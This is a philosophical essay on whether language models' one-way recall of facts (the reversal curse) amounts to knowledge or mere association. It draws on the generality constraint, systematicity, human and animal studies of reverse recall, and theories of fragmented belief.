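GPT-4o often adopted an answer even when the reasons given for it were bad, including guesses and vague memories. Kim and colleagues see this as a failure to handle unreliable evidence. That seems too harsh, because a vague memory is still some evidence, and the model stated less confidence than it did with good evidence. All the evidence was in the prompt, so the experiment tests how a model forms beliefs in context and reveals little about whether the facts in its weights have any justification.

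Reliability may be a more promising requirement for those facts. On this approach, a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually leads to the truth, whether or not the believer can defend it. Fierro and colleagues treat reliability as part of intellectual virtue, a definition accepted by 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists in their survey. It was the most popular of the five definitions among the philosophers. Their version is stricter than reliability alone because it requires that only truthfulness motivate the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein respond to the objection that next-token training aims at likely text instead of truth by arguing that the goal of a process doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they track the truth at least some of the time.

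Fierro and colleagues suggest that research on internals could help distinguish recall from guessing. For example, GPT-2 XL correctly answered where Madame de Montesson died, but it apparently guessed from the title "Madame". A behavioural test with that one question would count the answer as knowledge. The process behind it wasn't reliable enough for knowledge, though, because guessing this way would produce many false answers about French people who died elsewhere.

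## Whether one-way recall shows association and not knowledge

The reversal curse seems to support a simple argument that language models don't know facts:

1. Anyone who knows that A is B can use that fact starting from A or starting from B.
2. A model trained only on "A is B" can use it starting from A but not starting from B.
3. Therefore, the model doesn't know that A is B.
4. Therefore, it has only an association between A and B.

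Even if the argument works, it covers only facts that appear in one order in a model's training data, and large models have probably been trained on many facts in both orders. The last step also relies on the assumption that knowledge and mere association are the only options. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy responded to the original study with a milder description, "patchy LLM knowledge", as quoted by The Decoder.

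### Support from systematic thought

The best support for Premise 1 comes from two philosophical principles about thinking. One is the generality constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 and Clapp and Duhau (2011) examine in detail in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*. Roughly, someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for any property G they have a concept of, and that b is F, for any other thing b they can think about. So someone who can think that Tom Cruise is tall and that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is generous can also think that Tom Cruise is generous. If a system could produce "Tom Cruise is tall" but do nothing else with either part, we would have little reason to say that it was thinking about Tom Cruise.

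The other principle is Fodor's point that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this the systematicity of thought in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book, they wrote, might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language that way. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that most animals' thought is systematic too, and doubted that we would find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

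GPT-4 looks rather like the phrase-book speaker, since it could name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, draws a distinction that fits this case even better. An associative system retrieves in one direction only. If it stores the link 1 + 2 → 3, it can add, but it needs extra links such as 3 − 2 → 1 before it can subtract. A relational system stores the three numbers together as R(1, 2, 3) and can fill in whichever one is missing:

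R(1, 2, ?) → 3

R(?, 2, 3) → 1

An associative system could easily recall a fact in one direction but not the other, so if learners could never do one without the other, that would count against their being associative. Models trained on a fact in one order can recall it in that order but not in reverse, so by this test they store such facts associatively. This is good evidence about how the models work, but it shows that they lack knowledge only if knowledge requires storing facts as relations.

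Neither principle shows that one-way recall is association and not knowledge. Evans's constraint is about which thoughts someone can entertain, and as Clapp and Duhau point out, we can entertain a thought without believing it. John can entertain the thought that the girl loves him even if he is sure that she can't stand him. When a prompt states who Tom Cruise's mother is, GPT-4 can work out who her son is, so it can evidently represent the reversed fact, but it has trouble retrieving that fact from its weights.

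Clapp and Duhau add that the constraint is unclear until we decide what kind of ability it requires, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many variations on the thought a thinker must manage. People fail too if we are strict about all three, while being lenient about them makes the constraint trivial. Evans allowed that it might be an ideal that human thought only approximates, and *The generality of particular thought* defends a weaker version. To use the constraint against GPT-4, we would have to interpret "able to entertain" as "able to recall without help", which is much stricter than anything Evans proposed.

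Systematicity has a similar limit. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are different claims, and either could be true without the other, whereas a reverse query asks about the same fact starting from the other term. Fodor and Pylyshyn make an exception for vocabulary, because someone can learn what "cat" refers to without learning what "deciduous conifer" refers to. Facts about people's mothers are similar, since we have to learn each one separately. But the exception doesn't cover the reversal curse, which involves only one fact.

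A footnote in their paper describes a network that has one feature for John as the lover and an unrelated feature for John as the beloved. This network wouldn't explain why a thinker who can represent John in one role can also represent him in the other. Wang and Sun suspect that language models similarly use largely unrelated vectors for a person as the subject of a question and as the answer. If so, the model lacks a link from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son and may also have no single representation of her for the fact to be about. The separation can't be complete, though, because models can use a name in either role when the fact is in the prompt.

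### How well people recall in reverse

If knowledge can always be recalled in either direction, this should be true of what people learn. Psychologists have studied this with paired associates. A participant learns pairs of unrelated words, such as "absence" and "hollow", then sees one word and tries to recall the other.

Kahana, in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, reviews these experiments. In the first half of the 20th century, most psychologists believed that learning a pair created a stronger link forwards than backwards. In 1962, Asch and Ebenholtz proposed instead that an association is a single unit, which either word can bring back. They blamed the earlier results on the training procedure. Participants had repeatedly produced the second word in response to the first, so the second words had become easier to recall whatever the cue. (The fine-tuned Gemini model had a similar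 bias towards names that it had learned to produce.)

Later experiments with common words mostly found no difference between forward and backward recall. Kahana points out that this doesn't prove Asch and Ebenholtz right, because two separate links could be equally strong on average. In the notation of the small matrix, a memory with separate links for one pair of words is

W = γ₁baᵀ + γ₂abᵀ

Here γ₁ is the strength of the forward link from a to b, and γ₂ is the strength of the backward link. If γ₂ is zero, only forward recall is possible. If the two strengths vary independently from pair to pair, recalling b from a does not predict whether the same person can recall a from b. If the pair forms a single unit, success in one direction should predict success in the other.

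To find out, Kahana had 15 students study lists of 12 noun pairs. Each pair appeared on a screen for two seconds at a time, and the students saw it once, three times or five times. After a distracting task, they tried to recall every pair, and after another distracting task they tried again, in either the same direction or the opposite one. On the first test they recalled 56.9% of words forwards and 56.5% backwards. Kahana then measured how well the first result predicted the second, using a statistic called Yule's Q:

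Q = (both × neither − first only × second only) / (both × neither + first only × second only)

"Both" is the number of pairs a student recalled on both tests, and the other terms are counts of the same kind. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, a student recalls 48 on both tests, 34 on neither, 9 on the first only and 9 on the second only. Q is then (1,632 − 81) / (1,632 + 81), or about 0.91. Q would be close to zero if the two tests were unrelated. The students' average Q was 0.88 when both tests went in the same direction and 0.91 when they went in opposite directions. Recalling a pair forwards therefore predicted recalling it backwards about as well as it predicted recalling it forwards again.

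People don't always recall equally well in both directions. When they recall a list in any order, they are about twice as likely to move from one word to the word after it as to the word before it. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found better forward recall for both groups of three words and longer lists. *Associative Asymmetry in S-R vs R-S Recall of Double-Function Lists* reports worse backward recall even for pairs, in lists where every word came first in one pair and second in another. That design makes all the words equally familiar as answers, so Asch and Ebenholtz's explanation for earlier differences doesn't apply.

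Practice in one direction can also make recall more one-sided. In an experiment that Kahana describes, participants who already knew a list practised it forwards 15 times and became faster. When they switched to recalling it backwards, they slowed almost to their original speed. The psychologist who ran the experiment suggested that the memory might be symmetrical, while the skill of producing the answers had become directional. When a language model is trained to predict the next token on a fact written in one order, all its practice is likewise in one direction.

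Berglund and colleagues note that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, but say they know of no human effect as stark as the one in their models. Any differences Kahana's review found between forward and backward recall of pairs were typically below 10%, while GPT-3's accuracy on reverse queries was close to zero.

However, Kahana's students saw both words at once and could rehearse them in either order. During those two seconds, they were more like a model with the fact in its prompt than a model in training. Some of their backward recall may have come from backward rehearsal that the experiment didn't record.

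### Learned signs in people and monkeys

Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues, in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, used a test that requires no answer from the participant. They presented 31 people and two macaques with pictures paired with made-up spoken words. Each pair had a fixed order, with the picture first in some pairs and the word first in others. After three days, they scanned the participants' brains while occasionally presenting a wrong pairing. A stronger response to wrong pairings than to right ones is a sign of surprise, which means the participant has learned the pairs. The researchers also tested the reverse order, presenting right and wrong pairings equally often so that these trials couldn't teach the reversed pairs.

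People's brains responded more strongly to wrong pairings in both orders, with no significant difference between the two orders. The monkeys showed no sign of having learned the pairs after three days. After two more weeks they showed signs of having learned them, but only in the trained order. A second experiment used pairs of images and gave three monkeys rewards that depended on the images. These monkeys learned faster, but still in only one direction.

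After the second experiment, people also rated how familiar pairs seemed. They rated pairs in the trained order as slightly more familiar than the same pairs reversed, but rated the reversed pairs as far more familiar than wrong pairings that had appeared just as often. The researchers describe this as an illusion of having seen the reversed pairs before.

They also cite an experiment by Chartier and Fagot with 20 baboons, which allows a rough comparison:

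| Learner and task | Trained order | Reverse order | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students recalling word pairs | 56.9% | 56.5% | Near 0% |
| Baboons matching shapes | Above 80% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-3 on description-first facts | 96.7% | 0.1% | Near 0% |

The baboons relearned the pairs in reverse slightly better when the partners stayed the same than when they changed, so they may have had a weak backward link. The evidence about animals in general is inconclusive. In its published assessment of the brain-imaging study, the journal eLife described the evidence from macaques as incomplete because their experience and learning are hard to compare with those of humans. A few animals, including a sea lion and a beluga whale, have also reportedly reversed what they learned.

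These results give premise 1 some support as a claim about people, who can usually reverse a simple pair. But they also weaken the conclusion. "Absence" and "hollow" are unrelated, so a student who links them has learned an almost pure association, and it works in both directions. Recall in both directions therefore doesn't prove knowledge. And if premise 1 holds for every kind of knower, a baboon that picks the right partner four times out of five doesn't know which shape goes with which. It seems more natural to say that the baboon knows this in a limited way.

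Van Kerkoerle and colleagues instead take reversibility to be a necessary feature of symbols, because someone who understands the word "dog" can go from the word to the animal and from the animal to the word. On their account, one-way recall would be a reason to doubt that a name serves as a symbol for a person in the model, though a creature could still know things without using symbols.

### One proposition or two

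Premise 1 also assumes that the forward and reverse queries concern the same fact. But "A's mother is B" and "B's son is A" differ slightly in meaning, since the first can be true if A is a daughter and the second can be true if B is A's father. Reversing the first sentence without changing its content would require something like "B is the mother of A".

Berglund and colleagues avoid this problem in their main examples, which are identities. If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, then the first woman to travel to space was Valentina Tereshkova, because only one person can fit the description. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* likewise restricts the question to reverse queries whose answers follow from the learned fact.

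Philosophers disagree about whether two equivalent sentences express the same proposition. Some hold that a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true. The two sentences about Tereshkova are true in the same situations, so on this view anyone who believes one believes the other. A model that answers only the forward query would then have the information but be unable to use it for the reverse query.

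On another view, propositions have parts in a particular arrangement, so the two sentences can express different propositions. The model could then believe the first without believing the second, much as people don't believe many of the things that follow from their beliefs. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* calls this a lack of deductive omniscience and treats it as normal. Whichever view is right, failing the reverse query doesn't show that the model lacks the first belief.

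A critic could reply that failing to see such an obvious consequence is worse than failing to prove a difficult theorem. If someone agreed that Tereshkova was the first woman in space and then, in the same conversation, couldn't name the first woman in space, we would doubt that they had understood. But a model can answer in that situation because the fact is in its prompt, and it fails only when it has to recall the fact without that help. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023), a blog post, therefore attributes the reversal curse to the way models look up knowledge rather than to weak reasoning.

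For many facts, the reversed question has no single answer. Many things are in Seattle, so if a model is asked to name one and doesn't say the Space Needle, that omission doesn't show ignorance. Premise 1 is plausible only for questions that have a single answer.

The celebrity test has this problem to a small degree. Its reverse query asked GPT-4 to name any child of the parent, but only the celebrity counted as correct. The ten attempts were meant to make up for this. If a parent has four children and the model names each equally often, the chance of missing the celebrity every time is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. If the model names siblings 95% of the time, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But people write far more about celebrities than about their siblings, so a model that knew the whole family would be more likely to name the celebrity most often. So sibling answers probably account for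 few of GPT-4's failures.

### Information that is available for some questions only

*Fragmentation and Information Access* opens with the question of whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people can't think of one, although they know the word "dreamt" and can easily say how it ends when given it. So people can fail at reverse recall of a fact they surely know, even when the question has almost no other right answers. Premise 1 is therefore false as a claim about everything people know.

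Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that to explain what people do, we have to say both what information they have and under what conditions they can use it. They propose an access table, which *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) describes as a set of pairs. Each pair joins a situation where someone has to choose with the degrees of confidence that guide the choice. Philosophers call a mind fragmented when no single body of information guides everything it does.

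Here is a simplified access table for a model that has learned about Daphne Barrington from sentences that put her name first. It combines results from several models.

| Situation | Can the model use the fact? |
|---|---|
| Someone asks what Daphne Barrington directed | Often |
| Someone asks who directed "A Journey Through Time" | No |
| The same question comes with four names, including hers | Usually |
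| The same question comes with the original sentence in the prompt | Yes |

The person with the "mt" puzzle has a similar table. They would pick "dreamt" from a list of words at once. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo build a theory of decisions on this idea. In their theory, obvious logical information becomes available as a person's attention shifts. For example, someone who happens to think of dreams may suddenly see the answer. Step-by-step reasoning might help a model in a similar way.

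One objection is that this makes it too easy to credit something with information. We could write an access table for a dictionary, which "has" the word "dreamt" if someone opens it at the right page. A model that has memorised one sentence word for word has the information if the prompt repeats the beginning of that sentence. If every failure only shortens the list of conditions under which a system has a fact, no failure could show that the system lacks it.

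This is a good objection to treating any entry in the table as enough for knowledge, but we can answer it by setting stricter requirements for entries. The situation shouldn't supply the answer, so success with four names should count for less than success without them. An entry should also cover questions that nobody has tried. "Any question that identifies Daphne Barrington and asks what she directed" is one condition, but it covers countless wordings and perhaps several languages. The model with a memorised sentence has no entry that general. If we need a new entry for every wording that works, the table is only a record of outputs and gives us no reason to talk about information.

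An access table also doesn't explain why the information is available in some situations and not in others. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) treats fragmentation as a claim about how a mind stores information, to be investigated by examining the mind's internal workings. Researchers have done some of this work on language models and found that recall starts from the subject of the question, where the early layers gather what the model has stored about it.

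That arrangement may be closer to what philosophers call mental files, each of which collects what a thinker takes to be true of one thing. Murez (2021), in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, argues that files and fragments divide up information in different ways and that each explains something the other doesn't. A model with the reversal curse has an entry for Mary Lee Pfeiffer in its file on Tom Cruise, but no entry for Tom Cruise in its file on her. This predicts that the model will have trouble with any task that starts from her name, which a division by task alone wouldn't predict.

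### The case for one-way links

The argument's last step fails if a model can have something between a string association and a fact it can use in either direction. A one-way link between representations of things would fall in between, and it would explain why models can answer reworded questions, fail on reversed ones, and do better when given a list of names.

The evidence from rewording is weaker than it may look. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 on new sentences, but their templates change the words around a description more than the description itself. Any question about who composed "Abyssal Melodies" has to contain the title, so a link from the title to the name "Uriah Hawthorne" would be enough to answer every version, and that link could be only an association between two strings.

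A stronger test changes the string that identifies the subject. The edits to facts about Prince mostly passed this test, although there is contrary evidence about synonyms, and an edit may not store a fact the way training does. Still, a string association can't explain why a change made under one name carries over to another, unless both names already lead to something they share. Names for a well-known person or place probably share a representation of that person or place. It is harder to be sure that the model has formed such a representation of an invented composer who appears in 30 short sentences.

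It is also unclear whether a model that names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother has retrieved a representation of her or only her name. Asking where Tom Cruise's mother was born could help to distinguish the two, because the answer requires a further fact about her. A model that retrieves a representation of her should sometimes be able to give the birthplace directly, while a model that retrieves only her name would have to write the name first and then use it to recall the birthplace.

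Edited facts look more like links to names, since GPT-J combined them poorly and did better when it could write out the intermediate answers. It had combined its original facts more successfully, so ordinary training may create richer links. Some facts in a model are therefore best described as one-way links between entities, while for others the evidence may support only a link from an entity to a name.

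### What the accounts of belief conclude

An interpretationist has to decide which description best predicts the model's behaviour. If we say that the model believes Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", we can predict its answers to many differently worded questions about her. We will be wrong about questions that name the film and ask who directed it, so we need to add that the model has trouble recalling the belief when it is given the film. We make the same allowance for a person who knows the word "dreamt" but can't think of it when asked for an English word that ends in "mt".

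A wrong answer to a reverse query counts more against this interpretation than no answer does. A person who says "I don't know" has a gap in their beliefs, but one who names a different composer each time we reword the question seems to have no settled belief. The interpretationist should therefore want to know how often a model admits that it can't answer a reverse query. Tests that record only whether the answer was right don't measure this.

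For a dispositionalist, a model with one-way recall is an in-between case of belief. How close it comes to believing depends on how much weight we give the dispositions it lacks.

A representational realist can more readily count one-way recall as belief, because an internal state can be a belief even if some cues fail to activate it. Kai, who learned that garden snails are hermaphrodites, might not think of them when asked for an example of a hermaphrodite, but would still have the belief. A one-way link in a model could play enough of a belief's causal role if it leads to the right answers and the model can use it in further reasoning. If the link leads only to a name, the realist has a reason to deny that it is a belief.

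Training that restores reverse recall probably adds a second entry, and the accounts treat this differently. The dispositionalist and the interpretationist will both say that the model has moved closer to an ordinary belief, because it now answers in both directions. The number of entries behind those answers doesn't matter to them, at least until the facts change. If someone corrects only the forward entry, the model might name a new film for Daphne Barrington and still name her as the director of the old one. People usually change both answers at once, so a model that doesn't would again be harder to interpret.

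For the realist, adding the second entry doesn't change the first. If the link from Barrington to her film was a belief, it was one before the repair too. If it wasn't, adding a similar link in the other direction doesn't obviously make it one. Whether the two entries use the same representations of Barrington and her film matters more, especially to a realist like Fodor. If they do, the model has recorded one fact twice; otherwise, it has something closer to two separate pairings of phrases.

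Storing a fact as two entries doesn't by itself disqualify the repaired model from knowing it, since people may store facts that way too. Kahana concludes that the students' results fit either a single association or two links whose strengths are highly correlated. A similar experiment with a repaired model would ask about each fact twice, either in the same direction with different wordings or in opposite directions, and compare Q between the two conditions. If forward success predicted reverse success as well as it predicted success on another forward question, the two entries would at least behave like one. Some facts may be easier to learn than others, which would raise both values of Q, so this test works best alongside one that edits the forward answer and checks whether the reverse answer changes too.

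Knowledge requires more than belief. If it also requires reliability, a model's forward recall of a certain kind of fact may count as knowledge while its reverse recall doesn't. We could then say the model knows who Tom Cruise's mother is but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. This sounds contradictory only if both phrases mean having the same fact. In everyday speech, "knowing who" often means being able to answer a particular question, and people who know the word "dreamt" can truthfully say they don't know which English word ends in "mt".
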